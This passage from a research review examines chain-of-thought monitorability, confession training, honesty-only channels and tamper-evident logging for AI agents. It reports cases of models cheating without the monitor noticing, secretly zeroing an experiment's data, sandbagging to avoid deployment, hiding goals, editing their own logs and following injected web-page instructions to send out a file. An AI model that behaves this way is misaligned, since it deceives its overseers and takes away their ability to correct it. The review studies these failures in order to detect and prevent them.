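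A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its outputs. To discourage that, the researchers limited how far the model's outputs after a given piece of reasoning could change. They also capped the reward for reasoning that was already informative, so training worked mainly on the least informative texts. Training used no monitor, so the model had no particular monitor to evade.

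They applied the method to the small model that had learned to cheat silently. For comparison, they also tested one version without the limit on changes and another that simply rewarded longer reasoning.

| Training after the damage | Cheating programs | Correct programs | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
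| Information reward without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17% with the full method. Most of the drop came from less cheating rather than better detection, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. The model had mostly shifted towards reasoning that led to correct code, which it could already write. Extra text alone did little, as the result for length shows.

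Recovery was better in the customer-support case. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the conversations with a defect, and the monitor detected 93.1% of the remaining denials. Undetected denials fell from about 34% of these conversations to under 2%. For the model trained to be brief, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability. In this setting, a plain reward for longer reasoning did about as well.

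The method rewards reasoning that predicts the output, even if that reasoning leaves out the true cause. For example, "I will use the January rates" predicts the agent's choice without explaining it. Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning came to influence the output more, by cutting the reasoning short and measuring how much the output changed. Its influence grew in the programming and customer-support settings but not on a set of safety benchmarks, even though monitors had become better at predicting unsafe answers there. The researchers have not yet tested the method on agents that work over many steps, where sampling alternative continuations takes much more computation, or established whether the gains survive further training.

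Anwar and colleagues report that earlier work by MacDermott and colleagues found only limited and inconsistent gains from directly rewarding a model for its monitors' accuracy, possibly because a verdict of right or wrong gives the model little guidance on how to change its reasoning.

### Accidental exposure at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies disclosed in 2026 that rewards had reached reasoning text by mistake. Anthropic reported in April that a technical error had given the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved graphical interface use, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases a preference model read the reasoning. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

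Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other incidents, an error that exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes near the end of training and an earlier case involving Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic does not know whether the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning much. It replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did equally well, which suggests that the original wording carried no hidden code. But this test cannot detect omissions, because a paraphrase also leaves out whatever the original did. In another test, the model had to complete a secret side task without revealing it. It succeeded in 3.8% of sessions with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the exposure contributed to such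 abilities, but the model was also much more capable than its predecessors, and Anthropic reports no comparison with a version trained without the error.

OpenAI built a system to detect graders that had access to a model's reasoning, ran it over past training and found several cases. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account. In the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found that this access had no easily measurable effect on the rewards, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that model's monitorability score unaffected.

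This null result is informative because the tests behind the score can detect the damage when it is large. Guan and colleagues, who designed the tests, found that they flagged a model trained with direct reward pressure on its reasoning. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning, and nearly all of them involved more affected attempts than any of the released models. The properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

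Redwood Research's reviewer concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern about the exposure. The remaining concern is about changes too rare to show up in the score. For example, if the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and lost reward only then, that would be 15 attempts in a million. Over a long training run, the model might still learn to leave out the statements that overseers most want to read. The reviewer estimated a probability of about 3% that some suppression of this kind occurred.

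It is also hard to say how much pressure is too much. The graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two versions of the same grader with slightly different prompts. The reviewer estimated that such versions might disagree 3% of the time, so an effect of access on 1% of scores could go unnoticed. If the training run contained ten trillion tokens, up to

0.01 × 0.015 × 10¹³ = 1.5 billion

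tokens could have carried pressure on the reasoning. The ten trillion is a guess, because OpenAI does not publish the figure, but the answer may exceed the whole of many academic experiments. Schulz likewise calls it an open problem to compare the pressure in such experiments with the pressure in ordinary training.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. By November 2026, however, OpenAI was linking reinforcement learning to models' growing control over their reasoning text.

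The cause of the more recent decline is in dispute. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI staff attribute GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence and rule out direct pressure on its reasoning. The essay gives two reasons to doubt that intelligence explains all of the drop: it exceeds the earlier trend, and it is concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model. Spillover from rewards on outputs could explain that pattern, but so could training on a lot of text about monitoring, and outsiders cannot test either explanation.

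Even less is known about many models whose weights anyone can download. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* finds it unclear whether the developers of Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 applied rewards to the reasoning. This uncertainty also makes the laboratory tests harder to interpret. When Qwen3-8B's reasoning did not mention that a patient's sex had influenced its diagnosis, the cause could have been a limit of written reasoning or the model's training.

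### The case for leaving reasoning unrewarded

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out the main argument for keeping rewards away from reasoning. It starts from the argument from necessity, which holds that models can't do sufficiently difficult tasks without written reasoning. If the most serious harms need careful planning, some of that planning should appear in the text. They acknowledge that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Fewer tasks require written reasoning now than when they wrote.

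They also assume that people can understand the text. Models learn language from human writing and tend to keep using words in their ordinary senses. But a reward for correct answers doesn't require this, so the reasoning may drift away from readable English as developers do more reinforcement learning.

The next premise is that training that rewards only the final answer puts no pressure on the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, so the reasoning can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Spillover weakens this premise but does not refute it, since a reward applied only to the answer should still distort the reasoning less than one applied to the reasoning itself. A reward for acceptable-looking reasoning creates that pressure, as the OpenAI experiment showed, because it favours a change in the text whether or not the behaviour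 changes.

Finally, developers have no equally practical substitute for reading the reasoning text. Korbak and colleagues judge that tools for reading a network's internal activity need further breakthroughs before developers can rely on them to oversee agents. Making the reasoning text less informative would therefore do more harm than if other methods could replace it.

Developers who don't apply rewards to a model's reasoning lose a direct way to make it shorter, cheaper or less offensive. They also give up process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps and might make models think more safely or help with tasks whose results are hard to check. For these reasons, Korbak and colleagues don't propose an absolute rule against training on reasoning. They think a developer could reasonably use process supervision if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made the model only slightly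 harder to monitor. They make no recommendation on showing reasoning to users, because this would let the public report problems but also put companies under pressure to make the text look safe. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* goes further, with a commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to reasoning.

A more basic objection is that such a commitment covers only part of the problem. Redwood Research warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, since spillover and training on earlier models' outputs may matter more. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and that the oldest of these had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Even careful use of a monitor can create a selection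 effect. If developers repeatedly use it to find and fix the tasks on which models cheat openly, the remaining cheating will be the kind that doesn't show in the reasoning.

The information reward acts directly on reasoning and made it more informative, so rewarding reasoning is less dangerous in itself than rewarding it for looking acceptable. The evidence comes from one research group and mostly from deliberately damaged models, so it is weak support for using the method on a leading model whose reasoning is still readable.

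None of this protects an agent's closing summary in the same way. Users read the summary, so developers will reward it, and the effect of that reward depends on which summaries score well. After early internal trials of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised destructive shortcuts and attempts to gain extra access. In some, the bad action had already happened when the model took over, and training taught the model to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making things worse. These tasks gave no reward for finishing the work, so the model gained nothing by taking the shortcut and hiding it.

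## Training a separate channel for admitting faults

Developers can ask an agent for a second report after its closing summary and reward that report only for honesty. Agents often disclose things under questioning that they didn't volunteer, as Xu and colleagues found with coding agents. Anthropic describes a worse case, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment it was running, secretly replaced some of the experiment's data with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed this only after direct questions. *Be transparent only if asked* (Garfinkle, 2026) discusses the notes that OpenAI's agents left when they misbehaved.

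An agent can also lie when asked a question. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced confessions, a method of training models to answer such questions honestly.

### How a confession works

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model first answers the user as usual, and a system message then prompts it to report on that answer. The model lists every instruction, constraint and aim that the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It judges whether the answer met each one and gives its evidence, then adds any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

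In the revenue session, a good confession would list the corrected date filter, the tests and the new total at current exchange rates. It would mark the new total as failed, cite the timeout and the file dated 31 January, and add that the agent chose the old file without asking the developer.

During training, a judge model scores the report on whether the list of objectives is complete, the verdicts are accurate and the reporting model disclosed its uncertainties. The judge has no answer key. It also doesn't see the chain of thought, partly because OpenAI wants the method to keep working if reasoning text becomes unreadable.

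The judge's score affects only the reward for the confession. An agent that cheats without the main grader noticing keeps its full reward for the answer and earns a separate reward for admitting what it did. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained.

This removes the incentive that made concealment spread in the population model. If a developer instead adds a lie detector to the reward for the answer, the model may become honest or learn to evade the detector, as *Avoiding AI Deception* describes. The incentive to conceal would also return if developers began deducting points from answers because of what models confessed. Even with separate rewards, training on the answer could still affect the confession.

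### Why honesty might earn the most

Barak and colleagues compare the reward a model can get by cheating on a task with the reward it can get by lying about the cheating afterwards. Their argument doesn't assume that the judge is hard to fool.

Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model's expected reward is then higher if it cheats. Suppose also that when the judge asks for a confession, a denial has a 50% chance of succeeding. Confessing honestly is much easier than solving the task honestly, because the model only has to point to the line of code that tricks the tests. If *v* is the chance that the judge verifies an honest confession, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying whenever *v* is greater than 0.5.

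With *v* at 0.9, for example, honest confessions earn 0.4 more reward on average. Under the idealised update rule for reinforcement learning, with *η* at 0.1, the odds of an honest confession would grow by about 4% per update, so the share of honest confessions would rise from 10% to 90% in about 110 updates.

An admission is also easier for the judge to confirm than a claim that an answer has no faults, because the judge has to check only one fault rather than look for every possible one. Barak and colleagues add that blatant, deliberate cheating should be the easiest fault to prove, so the argument is strongest for the behaviour that developers most want reported.

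### Faults that the model or the judge can't recognise

A model can't confess to a mistake it doesn't know it made. If the revenue agent never noticed the date on the saved file, it would honestly report that the total used current rates. OpenAI found that in most failed confessions, the model was confused by ambiguous instructions or unaware of its error.

Models often notice what they are doing but may not regard it as a fault. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes machine-learning tasks that contain optional shortcuts, and examines 681 runs in which two judges agreed that the agent had gamed the task. In 291 runs (43%), the agent identified the shortcut in writing and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113 (17%), it questioned whether its method was valid. An agent in the first group has the facts it needs to confess, but it would also have to recognise that the shortcut went against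 the intent of the task.

The argument is also weak when the model understands its misconduct better than the judge does. A commenter on Barak and colleagues' post gave the example of a model that subtly tampers with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering unaided, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as inaccurate. The model would earn the reward 99.9% of the time by confessing only to a trivial fault, compared with 95% of the time by disclosing the tampering, so training would favour the trivial confession.

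OpenAI's researchers replied that they were exploring heavy penalties for leaving out tampering, and judges with more computing power than the model they judge. In the commenter's example, a stronger judge would help more than a heavy penalty. If the ordinary reward is one point and the penalty is *k*, leaving out the tampering earns 0.999 − 0.001*k* on average. This is less than the 0.95 earned by disclosing it only if *k* is greater than 49. But if the judge noticed the tampering 5% of the time, any penalty would make disclosure the better choice.

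The commenter suggested a bonus for the worst fault that a model accurately confesses. A bonus of about 0.05 points would be enough in this example. If the judge had only a 20% chance of understanding the explanation, the bonus would have to be about four points, which might lead models to exaggerate.

Other critics connected confessions to the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A model trained on a judge's verdicts could learn to report what it knows, or to report what a human reviewer would conclude from the visible evidence. Both behaviours earn the same reward when the reviewer would be right. But when the reviewer would be wrong, the judge sometimes marks the truth as false. These errors all favour the second behaviour, so they don't cancel out over many examples as random errors would.

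The OpenAI researchers answered that admitting a fault is safer for a model unless it can predict almost perfectly what it could get away with. They also hope to make honesty in confessions something like a reflex, which the model couldn't suppress even if it realised it was no longer in training. They acknowledged that a model might then put misleading material into its own context to make its confession inaccurate, and that they don't yet know how to prevent this.

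### A weak judge for both the answer and the confession

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model against a judge that was easy to fool because it was bad at counting. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths. One asked for a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write the required number in brackets after each sentence, whatever the sentence's true length, and the judge often accepted this.

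The judge, a weak model, became worse at recognising answers with the wrong word counts as training went on. It also judged the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model being trained admitted nearly every failure. In one confession about a letter from a chef trying tennis, that model marked the letter's content as satisfactory and the word counts as failed, and noted that it had labelled each sentence with a 12 or an 18.

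This is the best evidence for the argument so far, because the model had the same opportunity to exploit the judge in both places and did so only in its answers. But the misconduct was simple enough that even this judge could confirm it once the model pointed it out. The argument should work in a case like this, and the result doesn't test whether it also works for subtle tampering.

OpenAI also didn't repeat the experiment without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward. Barak expects accuracy would have stayed flat without it. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks accuracy might have risen anyway, because in similar unpublished experiments, models that learned to cheat didn't become less willing to admit it when asked later.

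### Before and after confession training

For its main tests, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, then gave it tasks unlike its training tasks to provoke cheating, made-up facts, broken instructions and scheming. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

OpenAI defines the 4.4% figure as a share of all answers, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it understates the share of violations the model didn't confess. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of answers, for instance, it would have failed to confess 4.4/40, or 11%, of its violations.

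Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. A separate judge sorted the confessions into five groups, which the revenue session can illustrate.

| What the model does in its confession | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Reports a failed objective and names the bad behaviour as the reason | The total does not meet the request for current rates, because it uses January's |
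| Mentions the behaviour but reports no failed objective because of it | The recomputation succeeded; the use of saved rates was a judgement call |
| Is unsure whether the behaviour occurred | The rates may have been out of date |
| Does not mention the behaviour | The date filter is correct and the tests pass |
| Denies the behaviour | The total uses current rates |

When the model had misbehaved, only the first kind counted as a good confession. Training made this kind more common, mostly by replacing confessions in which the model was unsure. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because the model usually denied the bad behaviour or didn't mention it even before training.

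Results got worse on one test, of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The prompt stated that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues read the failed confessions and judged most of them borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

They call this an apparent regression, but an overseer would most need the missing reason. The confession truthfully admits that some answers were wrong but doesn't give the real cause. A developer who had only this confession might conclude that the model was less capable than it was, which is the impression that sandbagging creates. Models also often fail to mention planted hints that changed their answers, so training for honesty may not be enough to make them report their motives.

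### Confessions compared with reasoning text

OpenAI rewards confessions for honesty but tries not to reward chains of thought for their content, so the two could fail in different ways. Joglekar and colleagues found that confessions still worked when the model answered without any written reasoning, which matters more as models come to need less of it.

A confession follows a fixed form. Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer every question on the form honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Because the model writes its chain of thought for its own use, such a problem can appear there.

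Barak and colleagues also gave monitors confessions, with or without the chain of thought, and scored the results with g-mean², OpenAI's monitorability metric. Monitors with confessions did worse than monitors with the chain of thought in many tests, but confessions improved the score in some. Many of these tests measure whether a hint or bias influenced an answer, which a model may not classify as a fault to confess. The researchers expect tests of cheating to give a fairer comparison.

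A model confessing faults in its own work might have an advantage over an outside monitor, because it has the same parameters that produced the answer and can draw on its internal states from when it wrote it. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested whether models report more accurately on their own sessions than on another model's.

### Teaching a model to admit factual errors

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) provide some evidence on that question in *Spilling the Beans*, using a simpler method called self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 high-school questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two short conversations for each. The model answered correctly in one and falsely in the other. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

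Li and colleagues then tested the model on long tasks in which it had a secret objective. For example, an agent that organised travel for conference visitors was instructed to book only American Airlines, despite much higher prices, and to keep this objective confidential. After each task, an interrogator asked the model whether it had hidden goals.

Without the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal, so its F1 score was 0. After the training, the average F1 was 0.98, and the model falsely admitted a hidden goal in at most 1% of the sessions that had none. Further questions drew out 28% to 100% of the hidden goal's details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training. Giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference on three of the four tasks.

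The training changed what the model admitted, but the model still pursued the secret objectives and evaded monitoring as well as before.

When Li and colleagues asked the trained model about sessions the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, it detected slightly fewer hidden objectives and recovered noticeably fewer details. This fits the idea that a model reports best on its own work. But the trained model also had to continue conversations another model had written, which could have affected its answers in other ways.

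The training worked only when it taught the model both to give false answers and to admit them. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, with the false answers supplied as context, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any task. This is probably because GPT-4.1 already answered the follow-up question correctly 99% of the time, so the admissions taught it nothing new. Training on false answers alone lowered its accuracy on that question to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on both apparently made the model less honest and corrected this at the same time, and the correction carried over to other situations.

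Another test used questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When the training rewarded the model for calling its wrong answer false, which was accurate but contradicted its own belief, most of the benefit disappeared. Much of it returned when the model was instead trained to state its mistaken belief. This suggests that the training strengthens a habit of reporting beliefs, not just a habit of calling answers false.

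Other work casts doubt on whether such habits are general. The experiments in *models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* trained models to give true or false answers on narrow questions, such as whether an author was male or female, and then tested them on topics that China censors. The training changed the models' answers on those topics in the same way whether the trained answers were true or false.

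Li and colleagues' model may also have seemed more honest because it had become worse at following instructions, since its secret instructions told it not to reveal its objective. The training lowered compliance with system instructions that conflicted with a user's request, from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. They also warn that a model may be less able to report a goal it acquired in training than one written in its instructions.

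Models that confess more readily could also be easier to manipulate. A commenter on the confessions post described extracting secrets from more than 20 models by asking them to fill in a field for restricted information that the user supposedly couldn't see.

### An honest-only channel

Training could make a model's confessions more honest in two ways. It might make the model more honest in general, or it might teach the model to always tell the truth in confessions, even if it lies elsewhere. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* summarises work in which researchers at Anthropic tried to separate these effects.

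The researchers used five settings in which models stated things they believed to be false, including three in which the models had been trained to lie. Further training on honest self-reports, using material unrelated to the lies, raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. General honesty training produced a higher rate, 65%.

The researchers then trained models to tell the truth inside a specially labeled block. To make the block distinct, they gave it an unusual writing style and trained the model to lie in its ordinary answers to questions it answered honestly inside the block. None of these methods worked better than training the model's ordinary answers to be honest and then adding the label when asking a question. Models still lied about the same information inside the block.

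The models had the information they needed to be honest. When the researchers asked them separately whether their own statements were false, they scored 0.82 to 0.88 at detecting lies. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true statement, so guessing would score 0.5.

Marks, whose group did this work, still expects a special channel to be possible, since models already write things in their reasoning that they leave out of their answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes a stricter separation. It trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers switch off while the model does its ordinary work. Training the adapter therefore can't change how the model does that work, whereas confession training adjusts parameters that the model also uses for its answers. But the reports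 still depend on the main model's parameters, so habits of concealment could carry over into them.

### Honesty or thoroughness

Marks doubts that confession training made OpenAI's model more honest. The untrained model already confessed fairly well, and neither the training tasks nor the tests gave it a particular reason to lie in its confessions. Joglekar and colleagues analyzed the trained model's failed confessions and found no intentional omissions. Marks asked for the same analysis of the untrained model, and Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, reported that they had done it and found none there either.

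If the model wasn't deliberately hiding anything before training, its confessions must have improved for some other reason. Marks's best guess is that the trained model checks its work more thoroughly, covers more points or is more inclined to admit a fault.

Marks at first also suspected that the model had merely learned the training judge's preferences, but withdrew the objection after Wu and Barak explained the tests. The tests used different tasks and a different judge, which looked for the specific misbehaviour each test was meant to provoke. Wu acknowledged that a subtler bias was possible. The training judge tended to prefer longer confessions, and a longer confession has more sentences that another judge could read as an admission. On some tests, the model did confess slightly more often to things it hadn't done.

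Barak agreed that OpenAI hadn't chosen the tests to provoke dishonest confessions, but said the trained model's confessions were better and more precise. Wu thought Marks could be right but would not rule out an increase in honesty. Wu also questioned how much the distinction matters, because trying harder to find the truth about one's own work is close to being more honest about it.

The distinction matters little to a developer who wants to know about careless mistakes. In the revenue session, a more thorough agent would reread the log and mention the January rates. But a thorough agent that wants to hide something can use the same skill to work out what the judge will miss. The results therefore give more reason to expect confessions to reveal ordinary errors than deliberate sabotage.

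A small independent reproduction of the word-count experiment supports Marks's explanation. Several open models without confession training often wrongly reported that their sentences had the right length. Most of these errors disappeared when the models were prompted to number every word before reporting. In the same project, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with confession training stayed honest when told that failed answers would count against it. When told to claim full success regardless of the truth, it admitted only about 3% of its failures.

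The finding of no intentional omissions also applies only to OpenAI's tests. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had hidden mistakes or made up data. Those cases would be a harder test of confessions because the models had already concealed something in their work.

To resolve the dispute, researchers would need a setting in which the untrained model lies when asked to confess. They could then train one copy with confession rewards and another to check its work more carefully, and compare how often each still lies. Marks also suggests asking for the confession as an ordinary follow-up question, to see whether the special format matters.

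Related work suggests that training may add little outside the situations it covers. Anthropic fine-tuned models to detect lies and found that in some cases they did only slightly better than models that were only prompted, and that larger prompted models often outperformed the fine-tuned ones. Its researchers also note that a lie detector assesses only what a model asserts, so it can miss omissions. A confession is better suited to catching omissions because the model must list what it should have done, and the judge can deduct points for gaps in the list.

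### Confessing to things that didn't happen

Models also confess to faults they don't have. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports tests of three models that had not been trained to show the traits they were asked about. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed to each of four traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in 17.5% to 20% of answers to relevant questions. The rate for the other two, both Qwen models, was 0% to 2.5%.

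The wording of the question can also shape the confession. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers questioned 14 models with different hidden quirks, and how often the models confessed varied greatly with the quirk and the prompt. A control model with no such quirk confessed in specific and alarming terms to pursuing users' attention and data, but the details came largely from the question.

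False confessions matter most when real misconduct is rare. Suppose an agent seriously misbehaves in 1% of sessions, confesses to 95% of those cases, and falsely confesses in 2% of the other sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it would make 95 true confessions and 198 false ones, so about two thirds would be false. The confessions could still save a developer a lot of work, because reading 293 sessions would uncover 95 of the 100 real cases. But the developer would need to check each confession against a record the agent hadn't written, and would still miss the five cases the agent didn't confess to.

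## Logging designs and records the agent does not write

To check a confession or a closing summary, a developer needs a record that the agent neither wrote nor could change. Logging designs differ on both points, as the failed request for exchange rates in the revenue session shows.

| Record | Who produces each entry | Who could change it | What it could contain about the failed request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
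| Closing summary | The model | The model, as it writes | Whatever the model mentions |
| Log inside the agent's program | The scaffold, or code wrapped around the agent | An agent with write access to that program or its files | The request, the 30-second wait and the error |
| Operating-system record | A separate monitoring program | Anyone who controls the machine | The network connection, then the opening of the saved file |
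| Service provider's log | The company that runs the exchange-rate service | That company | Whether the request arrived |

Agents that could edit their own records have sometimes done so, as with the markers lost in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that some of the models that the research nonprofit METR examined in early 2026 tried to hide what they had done.

### Records from inside the agent's program

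*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that wraps extra code around an agent's functions, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent. It produces three kinds of record. Operational records cover function calls, with one entry when a call starts and another when it finishes or fails. Contextual records cover exchanges with outside systems, such as websites and databases. Cognitive records contain the model's prompts and responses, along with any reasoning, plan or reflection that the wrapper can find in them.

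In the revenue session, the operational record would include the failed call and its duration, and the contextual record would include the service's address. The cognitive record would contain anything the model wrote about using the saved rates. The three records share identifiers, so a developer could read the model's explanation beside the events it refers to.

The wrapper measures a call's duration itself, but it only copies the model's reasoning, so the cognitive record is still a self-report. AlSayyad and colleagues want every record to be faithful to the agent's internal and external behaviour, but copying the reasoning can't guarantee that it matches the internal behaviour. They report no experiment, so their claims that AgentTrace has low overhead and is useful for security are still untested.

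In *VIGIL*, Cruz (2025) assigns diagnosis to a separate program. VIGIL reads up to 500 recent entries from another agent's structured log, usually covering the past 24 hours. Fixed rules give each entry an emotional label, used only for scoring, and an intensity from 0 to 1, so a long delay might become "frustration" at 0.9. By default, an entry's weight starts at its intensity and halves every 12 hours. VIGIL sorts the results into strengths, opportunities and failures, then proposes repairs. It limits prompt changes to a marked section of the prompt and leaves code changes for a person to review.

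Cruz tried VIGIL on one artificial agent that set reminders. From a log of 12 events, VIGIL found that the agent announced success before the reminder service had confirmed anything, with an average delay of 97 seconds, and proposed waiting for the confirmation. When one of VIGIL's own tools crashed during the run, VIGIL identified the faulty function call and suggested a repair, which a person then made. This shows that the design can work, but one short log is too little evidence to tell how often VIGIL would miss a fault or propose a harmful repair.

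VIGIL found the problem because the log contained the time of each confirmation as well as each announcement. If the agent's program had logged only the announcements, a separate reader would have had nothing to compare them with. The weighting could also hide a rare but serious failure. VIGIL treats frustration as a failure only at an intensity of 0.4 or more, so if that threshold applies to the weighted value, a single event at 0.9 would drop out of the diagnosis after about 14 hours.

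### Recording at the operating-system boundary

When an agent runs a script, the script can start other programs, and a log inside the agent's own program may contain only the original command. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore records events from outside that program, using eBPF, a technique for running small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. It records when the agent or any of its descendant programs opens a file, starts a program or makes a network connection. It also captures the messages between the agent and its model in unencrypted form.

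AgentSight then links the model's messages to the events that followed. It uses records of which program started which, the time between a message and an event (100 to 500 milliseconds), and matching details such as file names. A second language model reads the linked events and looks for problems. The events come from the operating system, but the second model's interpretation of them can be wrong.

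Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed three programming tasks, running each three times with and without it. The slowdown was 3.4% for exploring a project, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%.

The AgentSight paper also describes three case studies. In one, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model recognised that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In another, it identified an agent that kept repeating a failed search. In the third, six agents working on the same project sometimes delayed one another by locking shared files.

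These cases show that the method can capture useful evidence with only a modest slowdown, but not how many attacks it would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries where they record "tamper-proof", but none of their tests involved an agent that tried to interfere with the recording. The label also assumes that the agent doesn't control the operating system.

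### Linking "all tests pass" to a command

Even with a complete log, a developer still has to find the entries that support a particular claim. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose a rule for this. A check *p* verifies a completed task *T* only if

outcome(*p*) = pass, files used by *p* ⊇ files changed in *T*, and time(*p*) > time of the last edit in *T*.

The check must have passed, covered the changed files and run after the last change. In the revenue session, the agent claims that all 18 tests pass. Call 5 ran the tests and returned 18 passes and no failures. The only edit to the script was call 4, so the tests ran after the last change. If the log also records the exact version of the script tested, the developer can confirm that it is the version they now have.

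Other versions of the log would support different conclusions.

| Order of events in the log | What a reader can conclude |
| --- | --- |
| Edit, then tests with 18 passes | The tests passed on the edited script |
| Tests with 18 passes, then edit | The tests passed on an older script |
| Edit, then tests with no stored result | The tests ran, but their result is unknown |
| Edit, then tests with two failures | The claim is false for that run |
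| Edit, with no test command | Nothing in the log supports the claim |

If there is no test command, the developer can run the tests now. A pass would show that the claim is true of the current script, but not that the agent had any evidence when it wrote the claim. The agent may have guessed the result, inferred it from reading the test files or made it up, and the developer can't tell which from the log. If the script has changed since and nobody kept the earlier version, the developer can't find out whether it would have passed.

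A command's absence from the log is also weaker evidence that it never ran if the log has gaps. Another script might have started the tests without the agent's own program recording it. An operating-system record would probably include those tests, so their absence there would be stronger evidence that they never ran.

Even a recent pass shows only that the 18 tests passed, and those tests may not include an order from 31 March or check exchange rates.

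### How often agents' work goes unchecked

Khan and K S applied part of their rule to 45 sessions of real work by one developer, Khan, who used the Copilot agent in VS Code between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. Agents edited code in 893 episodes. In 224 of these (25.1%), a set of rules detected no check after the last code edit, such as running the changed program, opening a page in a browser or running formal tests.

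Khan then examined 30 episodes that the rules had labelled unverified and 30 that they had labelled verified. The labels were correct in 25 and 29 cases, which gives a corrected estimate of

0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 ≈ 0.234.

About one in four code-changing episodes ended unverified (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a check. An early version of the rules gave 42.1%, partly because it missed some of the informal ways agents test their work. Only 4.5% of the checks that the final version found were formal tests.

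The prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so an episode that ended with a failed test counts as verified. The share of episodes without a passing check could therefore be considerably higher than the share counted as unverified. But the developer may have tested some of the work by hand, which the agent's log wouldn't include. Khan and K S present the study as a pilot, and one person's work with one product can't establish a general rate.

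They also found that 186 of 322 to-do items (57.8%) had no check between the agent's edits and the moment it marked the item complete. The episode figure is a better guide to how much work remained unchecked. If an agent marked three items complete and then ran the tests once, all three would count toward the 57.8% even though the agent did check the work.

Of 3,548 requested edits, 40 were never confirmed as successful. A log that stored only requests would have listed these 40 as made, so a logger should store each request with its result, as Codex does.

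Soei also makes later changes to its records detectable. If *e*ᵢ is an entry and *H* is a function that turns data into a short code, the code stored with each entry is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

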